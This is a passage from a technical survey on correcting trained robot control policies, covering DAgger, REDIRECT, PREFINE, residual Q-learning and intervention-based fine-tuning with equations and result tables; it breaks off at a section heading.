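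For example, a robot might cross a hall with a wet patch two metres wide in the middle. It passes 1.5 metres to the right of the patch's centre, and a new reward favours passing on the left. Fine-tuning changes the network in small steps, so the path shifts gradually. Once it has shifted half a metre, it reaches the patch, where the penalty for entering it outweighs anything the robot gains by moving left, and the gradient pushes the path back to the right. Cao and colleagues prove that small changes to the weights deform the trajectories continuously, as long as the policy and the environment both respond continuously. With small enough steps, the path therefore can't skip over the patch. Larger steps might make it skip over, but they can also make training unstable.

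The delivery robot's junction has no such barrier, because the robot already goes round on 1% of its runs. Training can move probability from one route to the other without the robot ever steering between them. The barrier matters for a policy that picks a steering angle with a little random variation and never tries the other side.

Cao and colleagues' remedy, *ease-in-ease-out* fine-tuning, first removes the penalty on the barrier and trains the policy on the new reward. In the hall, the robot might now drive through the left part of the patch. The method then restores the penalty in stages, starting each stage from the previous stage's policy. It can raise the penalty gradually from zero, or apply the full penalty to a small part of the barrier and then enlarge that part. The second version provably reaches the best policy if there is a single connected barrier, the first penalised part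 separates the old route from the one learned without the penalty, the enlargements are small enough, and training succeeds at every stage.

The experiments counted how many steps in the environment each approach needed to come close to the desired return. These are averages in thousands:

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Ease-in-ease-out | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander, left side to right | over 300 | 75 | 232 |
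| Moon lander, right side to left | over 300 | 38 | 163 |
| Robot arm reaching round a wall, left to right | over 500 | 309 | over 500 |
| Four-legged walker, leg held low to high | 2,059 | 1,420 | 2,291 |
| Feeding a patient, spoon tilted up to down | over 2,000 | 416 | 494 |
| Driving round the largest barrier | 241 | 112 | 77 |

Plain fine-tuning was slower than training from scratch in several of these tasks, so retraining is worth considering when a barrier separates the old and new routes. In the driving task, training from scratch beat both kinds of fine-tuning, although results varied a lot between runs.

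Ease-in-ease-out requires knowing where the barrier is and having a safe place to train without its penalty. In the feeding task, the penalised spoon angles can put food on the patient's nose or chin, and the first stage removes the penalty on those angles. Cao and colleagues assume that a simulator will usually be available for this training.

Demonstrations from the far side avoid the barrier more easily. Imitation compares the policy's action with a recorded one and includes no penalty for the wet patch, so training does not push the policy back at the patch's edge. Nobody has to run the half-trained policies either. But if some demonstrations pass on the left and others on the right, a network that outputs an average of the recorded actions will drive straight into the water.

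### Copying good examples

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions more likely:

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded states and actions, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. For an amendment, the demonstrations show the acceptable route.

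This objective only counts errors in states that the demonstrator visited. After its first mistake, the policy may reach states that no demonstration covered, and then go wrong at every remaining step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a policy picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the demonstrator's states, its expected extra cost over $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and one error per thousand, that is 10, whereas errors that didn't compound would add only 0.1.

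Skilled operators make this problem worse when the aim is to correct a trained policy, because their demonstrations rarely include the situations the faulty robot gets into. An operator who always turns away before reaching the wet floor never shows the robot what to do when one wheel is already on it.

### Corrections in the states the agent reaches

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples by letting the learner choose the states:

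1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Ask an expert which action they would take in each of those states.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train on the whole set.
4. Repeat, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

After enough rounds, one of the policies satisfies

$$J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy over all the collected states. The number $u$ limits how much one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A robot with one wheel on the wet floor can back off, so $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. If one wrong move breaks the cup, the expert can't recover the run. In the worst case $u$ is as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. The proof also assumes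 a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks generally lack. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the bounds depend on the policy achieving a low error in the states it visits.

Human experts find DAgger awkward because they must either label states without controlling the robot, or share control with it and feel their commands take effect late. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the human decide who is in control. The policy drives until the human sees it entering an unsafe situation. The human then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control, and the algorithm records only the human's recovery actions.

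Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All the methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled steps. In the first 5,000 recorded samples of the test drives, the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the human-gated policy did neither. They consider this too little driving to be statistically meaningful, but the human-gated policy also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

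Human gating requires a supervisor who can react in time. The timing also matters because recording begins at the takeover. If the supervisor waits until a wheel touches the wet floor, the delivery robot learns to back out but may never learn to turn at the junction.

Other systems let the robot ask for help or do without the human. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a model of task progress to decide when the robot should request a correction. On a stacking task, success rose from 65% to 75% and then 80% over successive rounds. With an older rule for requesting help, success rose from 65% to 70% and then fell to 55%, so more corrections don't always produce a better policy. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) replaces the human with learned skills that take over where the policy stopped. It trains only on successful repairs and leaves out the policy's own actions,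 so that the robot doesn't learn to imitate the failure.

Corrective demonstrations may be worth only a little more than ordinary ones. *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on real robots and found that the corrective ones gave a relative improvement of 8.9%. That would raise a success rate of 50% to about 54.5%.

Corrections can also damage other skills. *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a robot manipulation contest. The team revised the expert's demonstrations wherever a policy kept failing, and recorded the expert continuing from states that the policy had reached. In a task that involved fitting letters into a board, this raised success on the letter O from 87.5% to 97.5% on a separate set of scenes. Success on the letter C fell from 100% to 98.75%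 on the development scenes, which a single failure in 80 scenes would explain. Other regressions are more worrying. Some earlier policies got better at grasping a bottle by its body but worse at grasping it by its cap, even though the training data still included the cap demonstrations. Another policy, trained without the older demonstrations, got worse on a reserve set of scenes, and the team rejected it.

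### Finding safe demonstrations by search

When a good simulator is available, a program can search for demonstrations. Software testers use *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many altered inputs to see what breaks it. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) applies fuzzing to sequences of actions.

Their method first searches for any run that completes the task, backing up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The points it backs up to are dangerous but survivable, so they make good test cases. A genetic algorithm then alters and recombines the successful run, favouring versions that earn a high return or reach new states. The versions that still complete the task become the demonstrations.

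To repair a policy, the method runs it from each dangerous point, with 1% of its actions replaced by random ones, and records where the policy fails. It then trains the policy further on the parts of the demonstrations near those failures. Demonstrations gradually increase from zero to half of each training batch, and the rest comes from the policy's own runs, so the data doesn't change abruptly. The method then repeats the tests, and the repair if necessary.

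Tappler and colleagues report that the share of failed tests in a small grid world with lava fell from 16% to 0.62%. The scale of their chart for this test ends near 3%, so the first figure may be a misprint for 1.6%. Further training without demonstrations did not reduce the failures.

Tappler and colleagues also repaired policies for two levels of Super Mario Bros. On Level 3, the first round removed nearly all the test failures, but the return stayed low because the policies kept failing at a place that the tests didn't cover. Adding demonstrations near that place solved the problem in the second round. On Level 4, the first round fixed most of the original faults but introduced others, and the policy became less safe overall. The second round fixed most of the new faults, though one test still failed in three of five runs. If they had rerun only the tests that the original policy failed,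 the first repair of Level 4 would have looked like a success.

### REDIRECT: replacing one moment of a demonstration

DAgger and the fuzzing method both need new runs. Zhang and colleagues' method, REDIRECT, works entirely from old recordings. It assumes that a flawed demonstration is fine up to some point and then goes wrong, as when the operator released the cup badly. Somebody has to label each demonstration as good or flawed, but nobody has to mark the moment of the mistake. The method then works as follows:

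1. **List possible turning points.** In each flawed demonstration, take the frames where the arm starts to move or reverses direction.
2. **Find comparable good moments.** For each such frame, find the 128 frames in the good demonstrations with the most similar position and velocity. Keep the four whose camera images match best, each from a different demonstration.
3. **Pick a reference.** Of those four, choose the one whose following motion is closest on average to that of the other three.
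4. **Measure the departure.** Calculate how far the flawed demonstration's next actions differ from the reference, relative to how much good demonstrations normally differ from each other.
5. **Locate the fault.** Choose the frame where this score rises most. If the scores at four frames are 0.4, 0.7, 6.1 and 7.0, the fault is at the third. The fourth has the highest score, but by then the robot has already gone wrong.
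6. **Write the new target.** Take the flawed demonstration's own observations around the fault and pair them with the actions from one good demonstration, kept in their original order.
7. **Train on both.** Fill half of each batch with these edited examples and half with ordinary good ones.

The sixth step gives the policy a good action for the images that used to lead to the bad one. In the seventh step, the method also rescales the gradient from the edits and removes any part that conflicts with the good demonstrations, a technique called gradient projection.

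Zhang and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks: picking up a cube, pushing it and stacking it. The mix of good and flawed demonstrations was the same as in the cup task, but here the flaw was an arm position off by 5 or 6 centimetres at a critical moment. The repair had 1% of the compute of full training, measured by how many training examples it processed. They repeated everything with three training seeds and tested each policy from 100 new starting positions:

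| Policy | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Original | 68.2% |
| Suppression of the flawed actions | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | 73.7% |
| REDIRECT | 90.3% |
| Retraining on good demonstrations | 93.1% |

REDIRECT thus recovered 89% of the difference between the original policy and the retrained one, and ordinary fine-tuning recovered 22%.

The real-robot trials used the cup task and a towel-folding task in which the flawed demonstrations left the corners misaligned. Each policy had 20 attempts. ACT and π0.5 are the two designs of policy:

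| Task and policy | Original | Fine-tuning on good data | REDIRECT | Retraining on good data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, π0.5 | 2 | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| Cup, ACT | 5 | 9 | 18 | 20 |
| Towel, π0.5 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 16 |

Zhang and colleagues also gave ordinary fine-tuning four times as much compute on the π0.5 cup task, and it succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts. Chance could easily explain the difference between 15 and 17. The longer fine-tuning took 55 minutes, compared with 15 for REDIRECT and more than 15 hours for retraining. REDIRECT's 15 minutes exclude the search for the faults. A developer with one robot and a labelled set of good demonstrations might reasonably prefer to wait another 40 minutes and use the simpler method. The time saved matters more to someone who has to try many repairs. But Zhang and colleagues ran the longer fine-tuning on only one task and reported no regression rate for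 it, so its effect on older skills is unknown.

### Which parts of REDIRECT matter

Zhang and colleagues removed or changed parts of the training step and repeated the simulated tests with the same budget:

| Training step | Success | Repair rate | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited examples only | 39.0% | 33.4% | 58.6% |
| Edited and good examples | 86.0% | 75.5% | 8.5% |
| Same, with a fixed weight on the edits | 85.3% | 78.8% | 11.4% |
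| Same, with gradient projection only | 84.7% | 74.6% | 10.0% |
| Same, with gradient rescaling only | 88.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% |
| Full method | 90.3% | 81.2% | 5.0% |

Training on the edits alone left the policy much worse than before the repair. The edits cover only a few frames around each fault, and the policy lost more than half of its earlier successes while learning them. Adding good demonstrations raised success by 47 points, whereas rescaling and projection together added about 4. Projection alone made the result slightly worse. There were only three training seeds, so these smaller differences could be partly noise.

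Other experiments kept the training step and changed the edited examples:

| Edited examples | Success | Repair rate | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good actions with their own observations | 77.8% | 44.0% | 7.7% |
| Edits at a random point in the flawed run | 81.3% | 59.6% | 9.7% |
| New source chosen for each block of actions | 82.0% | 71.3% | 12.9% |
| New source chosen at every step | 84.4% | 70.6% | 9.0% |
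| One source, with its timing shuffled | 86.3% | 73.6% | 7.4% |
| Average of the four closest good examples | 87.7% | 78.2% | 7.9% |
| Full method | 90.3% | 81.2% | 5.0% |

The first row tests the method's main idea by pairing the same good passages with the images recorded alongside them. This version repairs only about half as many failures as the full method. The policy evidently needs training on the good action in the situation where it goes wrong, which is also the reasoning behind DAgger. Copying a single demonstration works better than averaging four, but by less than 3 points. The difference would probably be larger if the four took different routes round an obstacle.

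The search for the fault doesn't have to be perfect. Its median error was zero frames, but it was off by more than five frames in about a quarter of the flawed demonstrations.

### Suppressing the fault or replacing it

The suppression method in these trials reverses the training signal, which moves the policy away from the flawed actions but doesn't supply a replacement. It raised mean success in simulation by only 2 points, and successes on the ACT cup task from 5 to 6 out of 20 attempts. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) criticises methods that penalise every step of a failed demonstration, because they discard the parts that were correct. Zhang and colleagues' suppression method acted only around the located fault and also trained on good demonstrations, so poor targeting doesn't explain the small gains.

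The missing target is a more likely explanation. A policy can move away from a bad release in any direction. On the cup task, suppression changed the robot's actions more after the release (by about 11% of their normal range) than around the fault (5%). REDIRECT changed them less after the release (3%) than around the fault (7%).

Suppression can work better when it targets activity inside the network. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robots that close the gripper on empty air and then continue as if holding the object. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another network's internal activity into separate features, to find features active during these failures. Fine-tuning then weakened those features and strengthened others that were active during successful runs.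 On average, the success rate rose by 22.1 percentage points, and the policies kept 89% of their earlier successes.

This result is much better than the one Zhang and colleagues got with suppression, but the two methods addressed different problems. Lee and colleagues' robots could already grasp an object and only had to stop acting as if they had grasped it. Their training also strengthened features linked to success, so it wasn't pure suppression. The policies in the cup task had also been trained on good releases, but suppression gave them no signal about which action to use at the point of failure.

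### Where the copied behaviour runs out

REDIRECT edits one place in each flawed demonstration. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a cube-stacking policy given 10 demonstrations with a bad grasp, 10 with a bad path and 10 with a bad placement. Success rose from 63.3% to 81.0%, compared with 89.3% for retraining. REDIRECT thus recovered 69% of the gain from retraining, with a regression rate of 12.7%. Each demonstration had only one fault. Zhang and colleagues leave the repair of several mistakes in one demonstration to future work, and nobody knows whether a second pass would undo part of the first.

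The method also needs a good example close to the fault. If every recording of the delivery robot crosses the wet floor, there is no dry route to copy. REDIRECT uses the best matches it can find, even poor ones, so if the closest good example comes from a rather different position, its actions may not fit. *Learning from Failure* (2026) builds corrections for robots in a similar way but makes none when the nearest successful state is too different. A company that has only the policy's weights can't use REDIRECT, because it has neither the good demonstrations nor the flawed ones.

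"Good" demonstrations usually have faults of their own, and these can persist through later training. Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*, studied policies that first clone imperfect demonstrations and then learn from a reward. A common way to keep this second stage stable is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy $\pi_D$:

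$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r_t - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right].$$

Gong and colleagues prove that this also limits improvement. When the reward depends only on the state, the new policy's average reward per step can differ from the cloned policy's by at most $\max|r|\sqrt{2HD}$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $D$ is the KL divergence from the new policy to the cloned one. But in a run of 100 steps, this limit exceeds the largest possible difference once $D$ passes 0.02, so the experiments are better evidence. A strong penalty preserves the demonstrators' faults. A simulated running robot scored 4,967 after cloning alone, 5,709 after further training with $\lambda = 1$ and 7,392 with $\lambda = 0.01$. But a weak penalty can lose the benefit of having demonstrations. A hopping robot improved from 1,673 to 2,619 with $\lambda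 = 1$, but scored only 1,626 with $\lambda = 0.001$.

Worse demonstrations also led to worse final policies when there was no penalty. Gong and colleagues therefore improve the demonstrations. They train the policy on the reward, record its runs, replace poorer demonstrations with better ones, clone a new policy from the result and repeat. In an aircraft attitude-control task, the second cycle reached 54% success, compared with 38% for a single cycle with a fixed penalty.

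Someone has to decide which demonstrations are better, and that choice affects the route the policy flies. When Gong and colleagues kept the shortest flights, the policy succeeded 54% of the time. When they kept the smoothest flights, it succeeded 42% of the time but flew much more smoothly, with a jerkiness score of 13 instead of 41.

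## Inferring the correction from comparisons and human interventions

People who watch two recordings of a robot can often tell which run was safer, even if they couldn't write a cost function or steer the robot themselves. A supervisor can also press a stop button when a run goes wrong. Such feedback is easy to give but carries less information than a cost function or a demonstration, so training has to get the rest from another source, usually the original policy.

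### From a comparison to a training loss

Verma and colleagues point out that people find it easier to say which of two drives was safer than to give one of them a score, such as 7.3 out of 10. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns these comparisons into training data. It assumes that every trajectory has a hidden score $r$, and that a person prefers trajectory $w$ to trajectory $l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when $w$ scores 2 higher than $l$.

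One way to use the model is to train a network to predict the scores, then train the policy to earn high scores. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which developers use widely on language models, trains the policy on the comparisons directly. Suppose a policy maximises its expected score minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the original policy $\pi_0$. The best such policy gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives

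$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

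Suppose somebody prefers the delivery robot's dry route to its wet one. Before training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training cuts the robot's wet-floor crossings from 99% of runs to 10%, the bracket is 6.79. The loss is then 0.41 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.001 with $\beta = 1$, so training with a smaller $\beta$ keeps moving the policy further from the original.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is a weakness. Suppose the robot can also stop at the edge of the wet floor. A policy that goes round on 90% of runs and crosses on 10% has the same loss as one that stops on 99%, goes round on 0.9% and crosses on 0.1%.

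### PREFINE: comparing actions in the same state

DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. Two trajectories of a robot soon reach different states, so most of their actions have no counterpart to compare with. Verma and colleagues' method, PREFINE, creates the missing counterparts. It needs a set of preferred trajectories, which are safe and earn a high reward, a set of unsafe ones, and a frozen copy of the original policy. Each round of training works like this:

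1. **Draw a batch** of trajectories from both sets.
2. **Sample an alternative to each safe action.** For each state in a preferred trajectory, sample an action from the current policy, and treat the recorded action as the better of the two.
3. **Sample an alternative to each unsafe action.** For each state in an unsafe trajectory, sample an action in the same way, but treat the sampled action as the better one.
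4. **Apply the DPO loss** to every pair, with the state as the prompt and the two actions as the answers.
5. **Add an imitation term,** $-\lambda \log \pi(a\mid s)$, for the recorded actions in the preferred trajectories.
6. **Update the policy,** and sample from the new version in the next round.

Verma and colleagues call the sampled actions *counterfactual* because they are what the policy might have done instead. In a dry corridor, the delivery robot's sampled action usually matches the recorded one, so the two terms cancel and the comparison has no effect. At the junction, a preferred recording turns away while the original policy almost always samples a crossing, so the comparison pushes the policy strongly towards turning. This effect weakens as the policy learns to turn.

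The sampled action may not be worse than the recorded one in a safe trajectory, or better in an unsafe one, because a safe trajectory may contain careless steps and an unsafe one is usually fine until shortly before the fault. Verma and colleagues also tried taking the alternative action from the nearest state in the opposite set of recordings, where they could find one, but this led to higher costs. They attribute the difference to noisier labels, and report label mismatches in about 60% of comparisons on a walking task, against 38% with sampled actions. These percentages are hard to interpret because they define a mismatch as a pair with different safety labels, which is what a useful comparison should have.

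PREFINE learns entirely from recordings, so unlike the primal-dual method, it never has to run the unsafe policy during training. It doesn't need the original reward either.

### What the correction cost in reward

Verma and colleagues tested PREFINE on 12 simulated control tasks, with 100 preferred and 20 unsafe trajectories for each. They made the original policies by cloning high-reward trajectories regardless of cost. These are six of the results, averaged over three cost limits and five random seeds. The cost is scaled so that the limit is 1:

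| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.13 |
| CarRun | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.93 | 0.75 | 9.81 | 0.03 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.93 | 0.66 | 8.24 | 0.33 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.23 |
| BallRun | 0.95 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 0.41 |

After correction, the policy still exceeded the limit in only one of the 12 tasks, CarCircle. Cloning the 100 preferred trajectories, without any comparisons, met the limit in only six. But the correction reduced reward by more than Verma and colleagues suggest when they call the loss minimal. Averaged over all 12 tasks, reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, and the policy kept at least 90% of its original reward only in AntVelocity and CarRun.

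Part of the difference between tasks comes from the recorded trajectories. In AntVelocity, the safe trajectories earned almost as much reward as the unsafe ones (2,485 against 2,668 on average), so the policy could become safe without losing much reward. In BallRun, the safe trajectories earned about a quarter as much as the unsafe ones (276 against 1,022). CarCircle doesn't fit this pattern, because its safe trajectories earned more than its unsafe ones.

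The imitation term was essential. Without it, the return collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps, although the cost fell lower than with the full method. A similar baseline that learned from preferences without imitation brought the cost of a running task to zero, but its reward fell from 0.99 to 0.28. Although the DPO loss refers to the original policy, it can't distinguish a robot that goes round from one that mostly stops. The imitation term separates the two because, with $\lambda = 1$, it adds 0.11 to the loss for the policy that goes round on 90% of runs and 4.7 for the one that does so on 0.9%.

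Verma and colleagues made these comparisons by sorting the trajectories by their recorded cost, without human judges. The two sets usually differed widely in cost. In AntVelocity, the average was 26 for the preferred trajectories and 225 for the unsafe ones. People choosing between two similar drives would make more mistakes, and the experiments don't measure how those mistakes would affect PREFINE.

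### Recovering the old reward from the old policy

PREFINE relies on safe, high-reward recordings to keep the agent doing its task. A company that has only a controller's weights and a list of complaints lacks these recordings. If it trains on the complaints alone, the agent may learn to avoid every penalty by doing nothing, a problem Li and Shi found. *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the original policy's probabilities can replace the missing reward.

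Their derivation assumes that the original policy maximises reward plus $\alpha$ times its *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are. Such a policy gives better actions higher probabilities:

$$\pi_0(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z_s}\exp\left(\frac{Q_0(s,a)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad Q_0(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[\alpha\log Z_{s'}\bigr].$$

$Q_0(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then following the policy, and $Z_s$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The amended policy should maximise $\omega r + r_R$, where $r$ is the unknown old reward, $\omega$ is its weight, and $r_R$ is a new reward, such as a penalty for crossing wet floors. The values for the combined task satisfy

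$$\hat Q(s,a) = \omega r(s,a) + r_R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\hat\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\bigl(\hat Q(s',a')/\hat\alpha\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the entropy weight of the new policy. Now define the *residual* value $Q_R = \hat Q - \omega Q_0$ and subtract $\omega$ times the equation for $Q_0$. The unknown reward $r$ cancels:

$$Q_R(s,a) = r_R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\hat\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\bigl(\hat Q(s',a')/\hat\alpha\bigr) - \omega\alpha\log Z_{s'}\Bigr].$$

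The remaining $\hat Q$ still contains $Q_0$. But the formula for $\pi_0$ gives $Q_0 = \alpha\log\pi_0 + \alpha\log Z$, so we can replace $\hat Q$ with $Q_R + \omega\alpha\log\pi_0 + \omega\alpha\log Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for every action in a state, it comes out of the sum and cancels the last term. Writing $\omega'$ for $\omega\alpha$ leaves the *residual Bellman equation*:

$$Q_R(s,a) = r_R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\hat\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\hat\alpha}\bigl(Q_R(s',a') + \omega'\log\pi_0(a'\mid s')\bigr)\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

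Every term on the right-hand side can be obtained from the new reward, the original policy and experience in the environment. The amended policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp\bigl((Q_R + \omega'\log\pi_0)/\hat\alpha\bigr)$.

At the delivery robot's junction, the original policy crosses 99 times as often as it goes round. The natural logarithm of 99 is 4.6, so crossing must be worth $4.6\alpha$ more than going round. We know the difference is 3 points, so $\alpha$ is about 0.65. If we keep the old entropy weight and set $\omega = 1$, a penalty of 3 makes the two routes equally likely, and a penalty of 4.4 reduces crossing to 10%. Someone with only the policy's weights could work out the 4.6 but not $\alpha$, so they wouldn't know how large a penalty to use. Li and colleagues therefore treat $\omega'$ as a setting to tune.

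The method also treats the original policy's faults as evidence of what is valuable. If the robot crosses wet floors because it copied careless operators, the policy's probabilities still imply that crossing earns a high reward, and the new penalty has to outweigh that reward.

In one test, Li and colleagues added a penalty for touching the edges of a parking space. A policy originally trained on a reward changed its whole path into the space to avoid the edges. A policy trained by imitation had been failing to stop inside the space, and the penalty corrected that too. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) applies the same idea to a planner that chooses actions while the agent runs, without changing the weights.

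### The KL penalty as a second reward

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, extended the idea to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning action values first. At each step, the agent receives

$$r_R(s,a) + \omega'\log\pi_0(a\mid s) - \hat\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

If both weights equal $\beta$, the last two terms become $-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, and their average is the usual KL penalty, which developers generally add to stop a policy from drifting away from the original. The derivation also shows that if the original policy is optimal for its old reward plus $\beta$ times its entropy, training with this penalty maximises the sum of the old and new rewards, again with an entropy bonus.

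Real policies rarely satisfy that assumption, so Wang and colleagues also tried setting the two weights separately. They gave three simulated bodies new goals: limiting the angle of a leg joint (HalfCheetah), jumping higher (Hopper) and moving sideways (Ant). The figures are the old and new rewards added together:

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5,357 | 5,134 | 4,875 |
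| New reward only | −1,314 | 3,715 | 4,341 |
| New reward and KL penalty | 5,419 | 3,864 | 4,019 |
| New reward and separate weights | 5,488 | 4,401 | 5,568 |
| Both true rewards | 5,556 | 5,143 | 6,185 |

Separate weights did better than the KL penalty on all three tasks. But on Hopper, every amended policy had a lower total than the original. With separate weights, the Hopper policy gained 5 points for jumping and lost 738 on its old task. Ant improved overall, but its old-task reward fell from 4,581 to 1,341.

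The comparison with the KL penalty is also hard to interpret, because the versions with separate weights gave $\log\pi_0$ 100 times as much weight on Ant and 10 times as much on Hopper. A KL penalty with a larger $\beta$ might have closed some of the gap.

### What an emergency stop rules out

Human-gated DAgger, described above, learns from what people do after they take control of a robot. Their decision to intervene is also informative, and sometimes it is all there is to learn from. A supervisor with only an emergency stop button can show that the robot was doing something wrong, but not what it should have done instead.

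Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyse how much a policy can learn from such stops. Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the probability that the supervisor presses the button when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each policy also has a *visitation distribution* $d(s,a)$, which gives the share of its time that it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted. The policy's rate of stops is the average of $\phi$ over this distribution:

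$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

If we allow every random policy, the visitation distributions form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle or a cube. Since $I$ is linear in $d$, the distributions of the policies with the fewest stops lie on one *face*, which may be a corner, an edge or something larger.

The delivery robot's possible policies at the junction form a triangle, with corners for crossing, going round and stopping at the edge. If the supervisor presses the button only when the robot crosses, every policy on the side between the other two corners avoids intervention. These policies range from always going round, which delivers every parcel, to always stopping, which delivers none. If the supervisor also presses the button when the robot stops, only the policy of always going round avoids intervention.

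Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on this face. A supervisor who intervenes whenever the agent departs from the best policy leaves only that policy on the face. A supervisor who objects only to a single action in a single state leaves many policies, most of which may be useless.

The clearest example is a simulated moon lander whose supervisor intervenes when it descends too fast near the ground. An earlier method, RLIF, trains a policy to avoid interventions and adds only a small bonus for randomness. The lander learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

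### Choosing the policy closest to the original

Pronovost and colleagues' own method, *residual intervention fine-tuning* (RIFT), uses the original policy to choose among the policies on the face. It minimises

$$I(d) + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\bigl[D\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence and $\omega$ is usually small. In practice, the agent runs until it finishes or the supervisor stops it. Each step earns a reward of 0, or −1 if it triggered a stop, and residual Q-learning updates the policy with these rewards. The loop repeats until stops are rare enough.

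Although a stop ends the run, the learner must still estimate the reward that would have followed. When Pronovost and colleagues treated stops as true endings, each stop cut off all later reward. The policy therefore learned to avoid stops even when they carried no penalty, and its success rate collapsed.

The best policy under this objective provably triggers fewer stops than the original, unless the original already triggers as few as possible. The original policy's KL divergence from itself is zero, so any different policy has a larger KL term and can achieve a lower total only by triggering fewer stops. If a bonus for randomness replaces the KL term, too large a bonus can increase the rate of stops.

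A second result is that, as $\omega$ approaches zero, RIFT selects a policy that behaves like an agent whose reward is $\log\pi_0(a\mid s)$ plus an entropy bonus, and which can take only actions from which it can still avoid every stop. This result assumes that some policy never triggers a stop.

Both results assume that the set of policies includes every stochastic policy, that training finds the exact optimum, and that the chance of a stop depends only on the current state and action. Neural networks meet the first two conditions only approximately, and a supervisor who reacts slowly violates the third. The proofs also need the KL term to be strictly convex, so that there is a single best policy. The published argument for strict convexity treats a concave term as convex, but the KL term is still strictly convex because two policies with different visitation distributions must behave differently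 in some state that both visit.

Neither result guarantees better performance at the task. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for picking a policy from the face can work for every reward, unless the face contains only one policy. RIFT's rule can fail in the delivery robot example. If the supervisor forbids only crossing, the closest permitted policy keeps the original ratio between stopping at the edge and going round. With the earlier ratio of nine to one, a policy that chose between the two at random would deliver five times as many parcels as RIFT's. With the ratio reversed, RIFT's policy would do much better than the random one.

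### Tests with a simulated supervisor

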